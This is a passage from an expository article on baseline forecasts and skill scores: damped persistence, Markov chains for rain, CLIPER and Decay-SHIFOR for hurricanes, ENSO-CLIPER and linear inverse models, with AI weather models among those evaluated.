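Climatology is thus the best forecast for white noise, and persistence is the best forecast for a random walk. One step ahead, the best forecast has the same error for white noise, red noise and a random walk, because its only error is the next shock. The errors differ at longer lead times. With φ = 0.99, a series behaves almost exactly like a random walk for the first dozen steps, and a short record may not show whether the series has an average to return to.

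### Estimating φ from a record

The usual estimate of φ is the autocorrelation of the record at one step. With N anomalies,

φ̂ = Σ x(t)x(t + 1) / Σ x(t)²

where the sum on top runs over the N − 1 neighbouring pairs and the sum below runs over all N values. This is the Yule–Walker method. Vyushin, Kushner and Zwiers (2012), in *Modeling and understanding persistence of climate variability*, used it on surface air temperatures from 1957 to 2002, after removing the seasonal cycle and any straight-line trend. Both would otherwise inflate the estimate, since two neighbouring summer months are warm whether or not anomalies persist.

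The estimates were high over the oceans and low deep inside the continents, as Hasselmann's account would suggest. They also depended on the data used. For monthly temperatures in the North Atlantic, the estimate was about 0.35 in one reanalysis and about 0.65 in a dataset based on station and ship measurements, a larger difference than chance could explain in a record of that length.

Short records also make estimates of φ too low. The six anomalies in the first table came from a process with φ = 0.8 and a true average of zero. Applying the formula to them directly gives φ̂ = 0.63. But a forecaster with only those six values would not know the true average and would have to subtract the sample average of 0.97, which lowers the estimate to 0.28.

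This happens because the average of a short record follows the record's own slow swings. Five of the six anomalies were above the true average, a sign of persistence. But three were above the record's own average of 0.97 and three were below it, so measuring from that average removed most of the evidence of persistence.

A standard approximation for the bias of this estimate is −(1 + 4φ)/N. For φ = 0.8, the bias is −0.14 with 30 values and −0.04 with 100. The typical estimate from 30 values is therefore 0.66, which implies a memory time of 2.4 steps when the true one is 4.5. Forecasters who use this estimate will shrink anomalies too quickly, which weakens the baseline and makes any model compared with it look better than it should.

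### Damped persistence

A damped forecast multiplies the present anomaly by some factor a. Its mean squared error is

⟨[x(t + k) − ax(t)]²⟩ = σ² − 2aσ²ρ(k) + a²σ² = σ²[1 − ρ(k)²] + σ²[a − ρ(k)]²

Only the last term depends on a, and it vanishes when a = ρ(k). The least-squares forecast is therefore ρ(k)x(t), with an error of σ²[1 − ρ(k)²]. For red noise, the forecast and its error are

F(t + k) = φᵏx(t)

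MSE = σ²(1 − φ²ᵏ)

A table in Fraedrich's 2007 article gives the error as σ²(1 − φᵏ), which must be a misprint. With φ = 0.8, this formula gives an error of 0.20σ² one step ahead, but the next shock alone contributes 0.36σ².

Suppose the day-to-day autocorrelation is 0.8 in the town that reached 18 °C on 10 April against an average of 14 °C. If the average is still 14 °C on 11 April, persistence forecasts 18 °C, climatology forecasts 14 °C and damped persistence forecasts 14 + 0.8 × 4 = 17.2 °C. Damped persistence is thus a weighted average of the other two, with weight ρ(k) on persistence and 1 − ρ(k) on climatology.

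The mix is never less accurate than either ingredient. With σ² = 1, the mean squared errors are:

| Autocorrelation ρ(k) | Persistence, 2(1 − ρ) | Climatology, 1 | Damped persistence, 1 − ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.96 |

The damped forecast is only slightly more accurate than persistence when the autocorrelation ρ is high, and only slightly more accurate than climatology when ρ is low. Its advantage over the better of the two is largest at ρ = 0.5, where persistence and climatology are equally accurate and the damped forecast has a quarter less error than either. Its skill score against climatology is ρ², which is never negative. For a river with a correlation of 0.23 between present and future flow, plain persistence scores −0.54 and the damped forecast scores +0.05.

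Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm's formula for the error of a persistence forecast has one part that grows with the starting anomaly and another that comes from later shocks and is the same for every start. Damping the forecast removes the first part. With φ = 0.8 and a start two standard deviations from average, damping reduces the error six steps ahead from 3.1σ² to 0.93σ².

The result holds for any stationary series, as long as the forecaster knows ρ(k) and uses only a multiple of the latest anomaly. For red noise, a single number φ sets the damping at every lead time, and older observations add no predictive information beyond the latest anomaly. No forecast made from a red-noise series' own history therefore has a smaller mean squared error than the damped forecast.

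The damping factor also does not have to be exact. If the true φ is 0.8 but a short record leads the forecaster to use 0.66, the forecast three steps ahead keeps 29% of the anomaly instead of 51%. Its mean squared error rises only from 0.74σ² to 0.79σ².

Forecasting centres have used damped persistence in routine work. In *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, Barnston, Li and colleagues describe how the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) predicted sea temperatures outside the tropics. IRI let the previous month's anomaly decay with a memory time of three months, so an anomaly of 1 °C became 0.72 °C after one month, 0.51 °C after two and 0.37 °C after three. For the tropical Pacific, where forecasters understand the physics better, IRI relied mainly on simulations.

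Red noise also gives a full probability distribution. If the shocks follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the anomaly k steps ahead is normal with mean φᵏx(t) and variance σ²(1 − φ²ᵏ). For example, if φ = 0.8, σ² = 1 and the present anomaly is 2, the distribution three steps ahead has a mean of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.86. The anomaly then has an 88% chance of still being above average and a 90% chance of lying between −0.4 and 2.4. As the lead time grows, the mean approaches zero and the standard deviation approaches σ, so the forecast gradually becomes climatology.

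The central value of the forecast has variance ρ²σ². At a correlation of 0.5, its standard deviation is half that of the weather, so a user who looks only at the central value will almost never see an extreme predicted. The distribution around that value shows the chance of an extreme.

### The case for the combined baseline

Murphy based his 1992 case for the mix on these errors. If the baseline should be the most accurate naive method, it should be the mix, which forecasters had largely ignored.

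The choice of baseline can change whether a model appears skillful. Suppose that at a lead time where ρ = 0.5, a model has a mean squared error of 0.80σ². Its skill score is +0.20 against either persistence or climatology, but −0.07 against the damped mix of the two. At ρ = 0.2 the choice between the mix and climatology hardly matters, because the mix's mean squared error is only 4% lower. Using the mix lowers the score most near the crossover, where persistence and climatology have equal errors and comparing a model with both might seem especially thorough.

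For the WeatherBench geopotential forecasts, the formula and the five-day correlation of 0.20 imply that damped persistence would have had an error of about 800, slightly below weekly climatology's 816. The simple neural network's error is 7% lower than climatology's, but about 5% lower than that of damped persistence.

The main objection to mixing climatology and persistence is that the mix needs a value of ρ at each lead time, season and place, while either forecast alone leaves little to estimate. Two authors with different records will therefore get different baselines. A poor estimate usually does little damage, as the example with φ = 0.66 shows, but authors need to report how they estimated ρ.

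Solar forecasting has largely adopted Murphy's view. Liu and colleagues follow published recommendations in the field and use the mix of climatology and persistence as their standard baseline. They apply it to the clear-sky index and call it CLIPER, a name hurricane forecasters use for a more elaborate regression.

### Rain or no rain

A yes-or-no event such as rain cannot shrink by a fifth, but its probability can. The counterpart of red noise is a Markov chain, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose it rains on a fraction p of all days, on a fraction a of the days that follow rain and on a fraction b of the days that follow dry weather. Write x = 1 for rain today and x = 0 for none. The chance of rain k days ahead is then

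P(k) = p + φᵏ(x − p), with φ = a − b

This is damped persistence again. The forecast starts from today's state and decays towards the long-run frequency.

In *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, Briggs and Ruppert estimated such chains for two American cities. In New York in the winter of 2000–01, it rained on 42% of the days after a wet day and 28% of the days after a dry one, so φ was only 0.14. The chance of rain two days later was about 33% after a wet day and 31% after a dry one.

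Repeating today's weather is a poor baseline when persistence is this weak. In a set of 321 forecasts for Oklahoma City, rain followed a wet day 27% of the time and a dry day 19% of the time. The best naive yes-or-no forecast was "dry" every day, since dry weather was more likely even after rain. It was right 79% of the time, compared with about 70% for persistence. One media outlet's forecasts were right 84% of the time. They had nearly 50% fewer errors than persistence, but their skill score against the best naive forecast was 0.25.

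Briggs and Ruppert also found where the skill came from by splitting the days by the previous day's weather. After wet days, this outlet scored 0.33 and a competitor 0.11, but after dry days the two were about equal.

The Brier score is the usual measure for probability forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, so lower scores are better. Fraedrich reports scores for Hamburg from a chain whose three states are rain, low layered cloud, and clear sky or fair-weather cumulus. He then added other measurements to the chain.

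| Forecast of rain in Hamburg | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.29 |
| Climatology | 0.25 |
| Markov chain | 0.19 |
| Markov chain with air pressure | 0.17 |
| Markov chain with all measurements at the station | 0.15 |
| The same with an upstream station added | 0.14 |

The third row can almost be calculated from the first two. For a chain with two states, the Brier scores are 2p(1 − p)(1 − φᵏ) for persistence, p(1 − p) for climatology and p(1 − p)(1 − φ²ᵏ) for the chain. Scores of 0.29 and 0.25 imply a correlation φᵏ of 0.42, and so a score of 0.21 for the chain. Fraedrich's chain did slightly better, probably because it also distinguishes cloudy skies from clear ones. His best version has a skill score of 0.52 against persistence, 0.44 against climatology and 0.26 against his plain chain.

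A good baseline can also improve the forecasts it is used to judge. In Melbourne, combining a Markov chain with a numerical weather model's rain forecasts raised the share of correct forecasts from 83% to 88%.

### An AI forecast four weeks ahead

Damped persistence is now also a baseline for machine-learning forecasts. In *Long-Range Distillation*, Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (December 2025) tested an AI model on forecasting the average temperature of a week centred 28 days ahead, a notoriously hard problem. Only a few decades of good data exist for learning such forecasts, so they used an existing AI model of the atmosphere and ocean to simulate about 15,000 years of weather. They trained a second model, DLESyM10K, on roughly 11,000 of those years to forecast week four directly, then adjusted it with real data from 1980 to 2016.

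They built the damped-persistence baseline separately for each point on the globe and each calendar month:

1. Average the temperature over the seven days before the forecast and subtract climatology.
2. Multiply this anomaly by a factor a, the least-squares slope between past anomalies and the anomalies four weeks later.
3. Add the result to the climatology of the target week.
4. Add random noise as large as the typical past error, many times over, to get a range of possible outcomes.

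They scored the forecasts for 2018–2022 with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a forecast distribution lies from the outcome and equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single number. The table shows the percentage improvement over a climatology made from the previous 20 years. The ECMWF row is for that centre's operational ensemble, a set of simulations started from slightly different conditions.

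| Improvement over climatology | Land | Ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Damped persistence | −9.5% | −4.3% |
| DLESyM10K | −2.9% | +6.1% |
| DLESyM10K without bias correction | −11.1% | −1.0% |
| ECMWF | −0.7% | +10.9% |

The AI model beat damped persistence over both land and ocean. Over land, its error was about 6% smaller with a correction for its average error in past forecasts, but larger without one. Even with the correction, it did not beat climatology, the harder baseline over land. Over the ocean, where temperatures change slowly, it had skill, though less than ECMWF. The best result over land, +2.5%, came from a linear inverse model, which extends red noise to many variables at once.

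In theory, damped persistence should never score worse than climatology, so its scores need an explanation, and the most likely one is warming. The slopes came from earlier decades, and if the averages did too, the forecasts pulled temperatures in 2018–2022 back towards a cooler climate. The climatology forecast it was compared with used the latest 20 years, so it was more up to date. The bell-shaped noise is a less likely cause, because Martin and colleagues tried a similar noise distribution in their linear inverse model and it barely changed the global score.

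### Where red noise fails

A trend breaks the assumption that anomalies return to a fixed average. Suppose the true average has risen by d since the years that supplied the climatology. Damped persistence treats that rise as part of the anomaly and shrinks it, so its mean squared error becomes

σ²(1 − ρ²) + d²(1 − ρ)²

Plain persistence avoids this problem over short leads because the latest observation already includes the rise. Its error stays at 2σ²(1 − ρ). The two forecasts have equal errors when d = σ, whatever the value of ρ. Once the average has moved by more than one standard deviation, damping towards the old average gives a larger error than plain persistence at every lead time. Updating the climatology or removing the trend restores the damped forecast's advantage.

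Damped persistence also fails to capture cycles. Because the factor φᵏ is always positive, it can forecast that a warm anomaly will fade but never that a cold one will follow. El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, often gives way to cooling within a year or two. Vyushin and colleagues found evidence of this in their temperature data. Month-to-month persistence increases from the western to the eastern tropical Pacific, where El Niño is strongest, but year-to-year persistence decreases in the same direction. The solar wind is also cyclic, and its autocorrelation recovers after 27 days, when the same streams return.

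Long memory is harder to detect. In red noise the autocorrelation shrinks by the same factor at every step, and with φ = 0.8 it is practically zero after 50 steps. In a long-memory process it follows a power law, falling roughly as k^(2H−2), where k is the number of steps and H, the Hurst exponent, lies between 0.5 and 1. With H = 0.8, the autocorrelation at 100 steps is still about 16% of its value at one step. The spectrum of such a process keeps rising towards the lowest frequencies, while that of red noise levels off.

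Vyushin and colleagues tested the red-noise and power-law descriptions by averaging monthly temperatures over each year. If monthly temperatures were red noise with a φ of 0.55, the correlation between one year's average and the next would be only 0.08. Under a pure power law with the same monthly correlation, it would remain 0.55. The observed value lay between these two predictions at about two thirds of the points on the globe. The same was true at 73% of points in simulations of the twentieth century by 17 climate models, and at 85% in long simulations with no change in greenhouse gases.

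They also compared how well each description fitted the spectrum, and neither was better overall. Researchers often fit red noise to all periods longer than two months but the power law only to periods longer than 18 months. When Vyushin and colleagues did this, the power law appeared to fit better over most of the oceans outside the tropics, but only because the two were fitted to different periods.

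They concluded that red noise gives a lower limit, and the power law an upper limit, for the persistence of climate over years to decades. A baseline that takes φ from monthly data and damps by φᵏ will therefore tend to be too weak at lead times of a year or more. Estimating ρ(k) directly at the forecast's lead time, as Martin and colleagues did for week four, avoids this problem in principle, but a 45-year record contains only four separate ten-year intervals for estimating it at a lead of ten years.

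## Stronger baselines for hurricanes and El Niño

Damped persistence predicts from the latest anomaly alone. Long records of hurricanes and Pacific temperatures also show how storms at a given place and season usually moved and what usually followed a warm spell. CLIPER, short for "climatology and persistence", is a regression that uses this extra information without simulating the atmosphere or ocean.

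### CLIPER for hurricane tracks

In the simplest persistence forecast, a hurricane keeps its present speed and direction. This soon goes wrong, since many Atlantic storms head west through the tropics and later curve north and east. CLIPER adjusts the forecast towards the tracks of earlier storms. Neumann published the first version, which forecast up to three days ahead, in 1972. The current version, CLIPER5, forecasts up to five days ahead.

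The regression starts from six predictors: the storm's latitude, longitude and maximum wind, the date, and the northward and eastward parts of the storm's motion. The operational code of the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) adds their squares and pairwise products, for a total of 27 terms. A product allows the effect of one predictor to depend on another. For example, Atlantic storms are more likely to curve north late in the season, so the same latitude should lead to different forecasts in July and November.

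Each equation gives the distance the storm will travel north or east during one 12-hour step:

distance = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₂₇x₂₇

Ten steps in two directions require 20 equations, and adding up the steps gives the track. The Atlantic code has a second set of 20 equations for storms in the far west of the basin.

Least squares sets the baseline's coefficients by minimizing the squared errors for past storms, from 1931–2004 in the Atlantic and 1949–2004 in the eastern Pacific (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*). The coefficients have not changed since, so recent storms did not affect the fit, and a rise in a model's skill from one year to the next cannot come from a change in the baseline's formula. But the baseline may slowly get weaker if storms no longer behave as they did before 2005.

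None of CLIPER5's six inputs measures the air around the storm, so the model gives the same forecast whether or not a ridge of high pressure is building across the storm's path. The storm's present motion reflects the winds steering it now, but the regression has no data on how those winds will change.

The baseline must also use only inputs that forecasters had at the time. After each season, the National Hurricane Center reconstructs every storm's "best track" from all the observations, and CLIPER5 has much smaller errors when it starts from these corrected positions. The Center scores operational forecasts against the version that starts from real-time estimates. Cangialosi and colleagues call this fairer because the forecasters worked from the same uncertain positions.

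### Intensity, and what happens over land

The matching baseline for intensity, a storm's maximum sustained wind, is SHIFOR (Statistical Hurricane Intensity Forecast). It is a similar regression, but it assumes the storm stays over water. Hurricanes weaken quickly over land, so SHIFOR makes large errors for storms that come ashore. A model could therefore look skillful against SHIFOR just because it includes coastlines.

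Decay-SHIFOR removes that advantage. It applies the SHIFOR forecast along the CLIPER5 track and reduces the wind at a typical rate wherever the track crosses land. If part of the area within 111 km of the storm's centre is still water, the reduction is proportionally smaller. About 28% of five-day Atlantic forecasts include some decay over land, compared with about 9% in the eastern Pacific, where most storms move away from the coast, according to *The National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Model Guidance Suite* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2022).

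In the Atlantic, this lowers the baseline's average error by 5–15% up to three days ahead. At five days it makes the forecasts slightly worse, because by then the CLIPER5 track is often too inaccurate to show whether the storm is over land.

### Damped persistence for a moving storm

CLIPER5 is hard to extend beyond five days because few storms last long enough to fit the equations. Only about 27% of Atlantic storm positions in the record belong to a system that still existed a week later. DeMaria and colleagues therefore built T-CLIPER, which moves the storm forward hour by hour with a velocity of

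v(t) = w(t)v₀ + [1 − w(t)]v_c, with w(t) = e^(−t/τ)

Here v₀ is the storm's initial motion and v_c is the average motion of past storms at the place and time of year the forecast has reached. This is damped persistence again, applied to motion. In the 2020 version, τ is 48 hours for east–west motion and 40 hours for north–south motion, so after two days the initial motion has a weight of 37% and 30%, respectively. For the rate at which a storm strengthens, τ is only 12 hours, and the weight after two days is below 2%. A storm's recent strengthening therefore helps little in predicting its intensity beyond the next day or so.

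T-CLIPER's track errors are about 5% larger than CLIPER5's in the Atlantic and about the same in the eastern Pacific. Replacing CLIPER5 with T-CLIPER would raise every model's Atlantic skill by a few percentage points at most, even though the forecasts would be unchanged. In the Southern Hemisphere, replacing the old CLIPER model with T-CLIPER would lower skill by much more, because T-CLIPER's errors there are 20–40% smaller up to three days ahead. For example, a model whose errors are 60% smaller than the old baseline's has a skill of 60%, but its skill would be only 43% against a baseline whose errors are 30% smaller than the old one's.

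### The 2025 hurricane season

Three of the Atlantic's 13 tropical storms in 2025 reached Category 5, the highest hurricane category. The table compares the Center's official forecasts with the two baselines. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.85 km) and intensity errors in knots (1.85 km/h). Skill here is calculated from the average size of the errors, without squaring them.

| Atlantic, 2025 | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 120 h |
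|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official track error | 32.6 | 53.4 | 85.2 | 162.0 |
| CLIPER5 track error | 89.2 | 190.6 | 293.6 | 438.5 |
| Track skill | 63.5% | 72.0% | 71.0% | 63.1% |
| Official intensity error | 9.2 | 13.7 | 15.8 | 20.4 |
| Decay-SHIFOR intensity error | 13.3 | 23.1 | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Intensity skill | 30.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 46.0% |

Track skill is highest two to three days ahead. It is only 52% at 12 hours, because the storm's current motion still predicts its track well and forecasters have less to add.

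The intensity forecasts that year were less accurate than usual but more skillful. Their average error at 120 hours was 20.4 knots, 50% above the mean of 13.6 for the previous five years. The error of the Decay-SHIFOR baseline rose by 90%, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, so the forecasts' skill relative to it rose from 31.7% to 46.0%.

The season had 23 episodes of rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. A regression fitted to average behaviour will rarely predict one. The official forecasts also missed part of the strengthening, with winds at 120 hours 8.8 knots too low on average, but they missed much less than the baseline did. The five-day figures come from 64 forecasts of a handful of storms, so the exact size of the rise in skill is unreliable.

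The US government sets the Center yearly targets for accuracy, not skill. The 2025 targets for 48-hour forecasts were errors of 52 nautical miles in track and 10 knots in intensity. The Center missed both, although its track and intensity skill were near their highest ever. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute the missed intensity target mainly to the large share of rapidly intensifying storms.

Better accuracy can be just as misleading when the storms are easy to predict. In the eastern Pacific, the official track error at 12 hours was 17% below its five-year mean, but the error of the CLIPER5 baseline was also 15% below its mean, so skill rose only from 41.4% to 42.6%. At 120 hours, the official error fell by 26% and the baseline's by only 1%, so easier storms explain almost none of the improvement.

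### Google DeepMind's model and a model that failed

In 2025 the National Hurricane Center used AI models in its real-time forecasting for the first time. Conventional weather models solve the equations of atmospheric motion, whereas the AI models learn mostly from reanalyses, according to the Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*. The best AI model was Google DeepMind's, which makes many forecasts and averages them. The next table gives track errors in nautical miles for cases in which every model made a forecast. It leaves out the season's first storms, which came before DeepMind's forecasts were available.

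| Track error, 2025 | Atlantic, 48 h | Atlantic, 120 h | Eastern Pacific, 48 h | Eastern Pacific, 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPER5 | 191.0 | 428.8 | 149.0 | 403.7 |
| Official forecast | 49.2 | 168.5 | 41.1 | 111.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 41.4 | 173.1 | 38.7 | 87.3 |
| ECMWF global model | 65.2 | 174.5 | 54.0 | 136.1 |
| US global model (GFS) | 78.9 | 362.3 | 54.5 | 159.1 |

DeepMind's model beat the official Atlantic forecasts at every lead time up to four days and was slightly worse at five. In the eastern Pacific it was the most accurate from two days onwards, with a skill of 78% at five days against the forecasters' 72%. The GFS had a five-day skill of only 16% in the Atlantic.

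Skill measured against CLIPER5 understates the differences between good models. At 48 hours in the Atlantic, DeepMind's error was 16% smaller than the official forecast's, but its skill was only four points higher, at 78% versus 74%. When the baseline's error is four times a model's, even a large improvement in the model adds only a few points of skill.

In the eastern Pacific, the ECMWF model, one of the world's leading weather models, predicted storms' winds less accurately than Decay-SHIFOR, a regression that used no weather data. Its intensity errors were 4% to 11% larger at all eight lead times from 12 to 120 hours, and Cangialosi and colleagues describe it as having no intensity skill there. Its track forecasts for the same storms did have skill, at 64% for 48 hours.

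PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?* reports that forecasters typically ignore both the ECMWF model and the GFS when predicting intensity. The strongest winds blow in a small ring around the storm's eye, and a global model's grid is too coarse to represent it well. An intensity error of 18.6 knots at 48 hours is hard to judge alone, but the Decay-SHIFOR baseline had a smaller error, 16.8 knots, for the same forecasts.

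### A CLIPER for El Niño

El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña, are the two phases of the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO). In the mid-1990s researchers usually scored ENSO models against persistence of the latest temperature anomaly. Knaff and Landsea thought this baseline much too easy to beat and gave an example. In September 1987 the eastern Pacific was 2.03 °C warmer than average. By January 1988 the anomaly had dropped to 0.75 °C, and within months a strong La Niña had set in. Persistence from January would have predicted continued warmth, so any model that predicted a return to normal would have earned credit for skill, even though the temperature had already been falling since September.

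*An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme* (Knaff and Landsea, 1997) describes an alternative baseline called ENSO-CLIPER, a set of regressions that predicts three-month averages of five indices. Four are sea temperature anomalies in different parts of the equatorial Pacific, including Niño 3.4, a central region between 120° and 170° W. The fifth, the Southern Oscillation Index, compares the air pressure in Tahiti with that in Darwin, Australia.

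The regression for each index may choose from 14 predictors:

- the index's own average over the last one, three or five months
- its trend over the same three periods, for example the October–December average minus the July–September average
- the three-month average and three-month trend of each of the other four indices

Knaff and Landsea used data from 1950 to 1994 and fitted a separate equation for every index, starting month and lead time, 480 in all. For each equation, they used a search algorithm to look for the best combination of predictors. A predictor stayed only if it was statistically significant and explained at least 2.5% more of the variance. To limit overfitting, an equation could include at most one of the index's own three averages and one of its three trends. In 69 cases no predictor qualified, so the forecast was climatology.

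Two of the equations for Niño 3.4, both for forecasts issued on 1 January, show how the method works:

January–March = 0.07 + 0.69 × (December anomaly)

October–December = 0.04 − 0.90 × (average of the last three months) + 2.43 × (three-month trend of Niño 4)

Niño 4 is the region further west. The equation for January–March is damped persistence plus a small constant. The one for October–December reverses the sign, which damped persistence cannot do. If Niño 3.4 has been 1.5 °C above average since October and Niño 4 is steady, the forecast is 1.1 °C for January–March and −1.3 °C for the following October–December.

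A regression always fits the data used to build it better than it fits new data, and a baseline is no exception. Knaff and Landsea corrected for this with a standard estimate. If an equation with M predictors and N past cases explains a share R² of the variance, the share to expect in future is about

R² − 2(M/N)(1 − R²)/(1 − M/N)

For the October–December equation, with two predictors and 43 years, this lowers the expected correlation from 0.63 to 0.59. The next table gives the corrected share of variance explained for Niño 3.4, averaged over the year.

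| Months ahead | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6–8 | 9–11 | 12–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 74% | 34% | 7% | 0% | 3% |
| ENSO-CLIPER | 81% | 55% | 34% | 24% | 18% |

The advantage is greatest at 6–8 months, the lead time at which researchers most often compared models. (The 3% for persistence at 12–14 months comes from a negative correlation, so the unchanged anomaly would point the wrong way.)

In December 1996, when the Pacific was slightly cool, ENSO-CLIPER predicted near-normal conditions for early 1997 and a moderate El Niño for the end of the year. Knaff and Landsea submitted the final version of their paper in February 1997, before one of the strongest El Niños of the century began that spring.

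### The 1997–98 El Niño

The 1997–98 El Niño was the first big one that many groups tried to predict as it happened. Landsea and Knaff (2000), in *How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting the Very Strong 1997–98 El Niño?*, compared 12 models with persistence and ENSO-CLIPER. Some models were statistical, and the others were dynamical, meaning they simulated at least the ocean from physical equations. At each lead time there were seven forecasts, one for each season from early 1997 to mid-1998.

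The table gives the root-mean-square error in °C for Niño 3.4. The NCEP model simulated the ocean and the atmosphere and did not run beyond eight months. Canonical correlation analysis is a statistical method that matches patterns in past observations with the patterns that followed.

| Months ahead | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6–8 | 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.19 | 1.96 | 2.06 | 2.12 |
| ENSO-CLIPER | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 1.38 |
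| NCEP dynamical model | 0.48 | 0.82 | 1.11 | – |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.13 |

At a lead of two seasons (6–8 months), the NCEP model's error was 1.11 °C. Its skill score was +46% against persistence but −5% against ENSO-CLIPER. Both scores use the same forecasts and observations, so whether the model had skill depended only on the baseline.

None of the 12 models beat ENSO-CLIPER at leads of up to eight months, and Landsea and Knaff concluded that there was "essentially no skill" in forecasting the event at those leads. Canonical correlation analysis beat ENSO-CLIPER at longer leads, as did two other models by smaller margins.

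At two seasons' lead, the NCEP model and ENSO-CLIPER differed by 0.05 °C over seven forecasts, which is far too small a gap to show that either was better. Landsea and Knaff thought the sample too small for meaningful significance tests. The evidence against persistence as a baseline is much stronger. Its error at this lead was roughly twice that of ENSO-CLIPER, so a mediocre model could easily beat it.

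Landsea and Knaff also asked whether the forecasts were useful. They counted a Niño 3.4 forecast as useful if its error was below 1 °C, small enough to tell a strong El Niño from a weak one. Over the whole event, neither the models nor ENSO-CLIPER met this standard at leads beyond five months. At two seasons' lead, every method predicted a peak at most half as high as the real one.

The dynamical models' reputation came largely from their forecasts of the event's onset. For the two forecasts around the onset, the NCEP model had an error of 0.22 °C at two seasons' lead, compared with 0.32 °C for ENSO-CLIPER. For the two around the end, the NCEP model's error was 1.43 °C and ENSO-CLIPER's was 0.41 °C. In 1998 the journal *Science* reported that models had won big, based on an analysis that covered only the onset.

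National weather services correctly predicted El Niño's effects on winter weather half a year ahead. They could do this without a dynamical model because El Niño events tend to last into the northern winter and peak then, and forecasters knew from earlier events that the southern United States would probably be wet and the north warm.

Landsea and Knaff extended the comparison to ten years of forecasts, from 1993 to 2002, in a later abstract, *How much "skill" was there in forecasting ENSO from 1996 through 2002*. They again found that some statistical and dynamical models could not beat ENSO-CLIPER, which implies that others could. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for the El Niño models of 2025–26. These models may well do better than those of the 1990s, but a good score against persistence would not be enough to show it.

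### The linear inverse model

ENSO-CLIPER uses a different equation for each lead time. A linear inverse model instead describes how several anomalies change together over one short step, then repeats that step as often as necessary. It is red noise with a matrix in place of φ:

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + z(t + 1)

Here x(t) is a list of n anomalies, such as sea temperatures in different regions, and z is a list of random shocks. A is an n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the effect of anomaly j now on anomaly i one step later. If every entry off the diagonal is zero, the model is n separate red-noise series.

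The estimate of A works in the same way as the estimate of φ. Let C(k) be the matrix of lagged covariances, whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of anomaly i at time t + k and anomaly j at time t:

C(k) = ⟨x(t + k)x(t)ᵀ⟩

Multiply the model by x(t)ᵀ and average over many starting times. The shocks average out, as they did for a single variable, which leaves C(1) = AC(0), and therefore

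A = C(1)C(0)⁻¹

With one variable, this is the covariance at a lag of one step divided by the variance, which is φ. With several, each row of A holds the coefficients from an ordinary least-squares regression of one future anomaly on all the present ones. The method is called "inverse" because it infers the system's rules from observations, whereas a dynamical model starts from physical laws.

The forecast k steps ahead and the covariance matrix of its errors are

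F(t + k) = Aᵏx(t)

error covariance = C(0) − AᵏC(0)(Aᵏ)ᵀ

For one variable, these reduce to the damped forecast φᵏx(t) and its error variance σ²(1 − φ²ᵏ). The model can also be checked against the covariances at longer lags. If the system is linear with short-lived shocks, C(k)C(0)⁻¹ must equal Aᵏ, where A is the matrix estimated from one step.

A map of the Pacific may have thousands of grid points, so the matrix A would have millions of entries, and no record is long enough to estimate them all. Researchers therefore usually summarize the map with a small number of patterns first. With twenty patterns, A has only 400 entries.

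Unlike one-variable red noise, this model can predict growth, because one anomaly can feed another. Suppose T is the surface temperature anomaly in the eastern Pacific, H measures the extra heat stored beneath the surface, and each step is one season:

T(t + 1) = 0.8T(t) + 0.6H(t)

H(t + 1) = −0.2T(t) + 0.8H(t)

Stored heat warms the surface, and a warm surface drains the store. (The coefficients are invented, but the mechanism is roughly the one behind El Niño.) If the surface starts at its average temperature with one unit of stored heat below it, the forecast without further shocks is:

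| Season | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature, T | 0 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.48 | −0.07 | −0.36 |
| Stored heat, H | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.15 |

The surface warms for three seasons, then cools, and drops below average after two years. Damped persistence of the surface temperature would start from zero and forecast zero throughout. The growth is temporary because all the eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in magnitude (here about 0.87), so both anomalies eventually die away, although they can grow first.

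Penland and Magorian published a linear inverse model of El Niño in 1993, and its record against ENSO-CLIPER is mixed. In real-time forecasts for 1993–96, it was the only one of five models to clearly beat ENSO-CLIPER, and only at lead times of 9–11 months, where its error was 0.4 °C smaller over eight forecasts. For the eastern Pacific in 1997–98, its errors were larger than ENSO-CLIPER's at every lead time (1.98 °C against 1.61 °C at 6–8 months), and at the shortest lead it was slightly worse even than persistence. One possible reason is that El Niño anomalies persist much better through some seasons than others, and the model uses the same matrix for every month, while ENSO-CLIPER has separate equations for each starting month.

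Linear inverse models have since become baselines themselves, including for climate forecasts up to a decade ahead.

### The dispute over "no skill"

If skill is meant to measure the value of understanding or simulating a system, a model should get no credit for what anyone could obtain by applying a routine procedure to old records. The baseline should therefore be the best forecast available without physical insight. Murphy argued in the same way for combining climatology and persistence, and CLIPER adds the recent trend and the typical course of past events. Knaff and Landsea chose their predictors "to avoid any pretense of predictive ability" based on physics.

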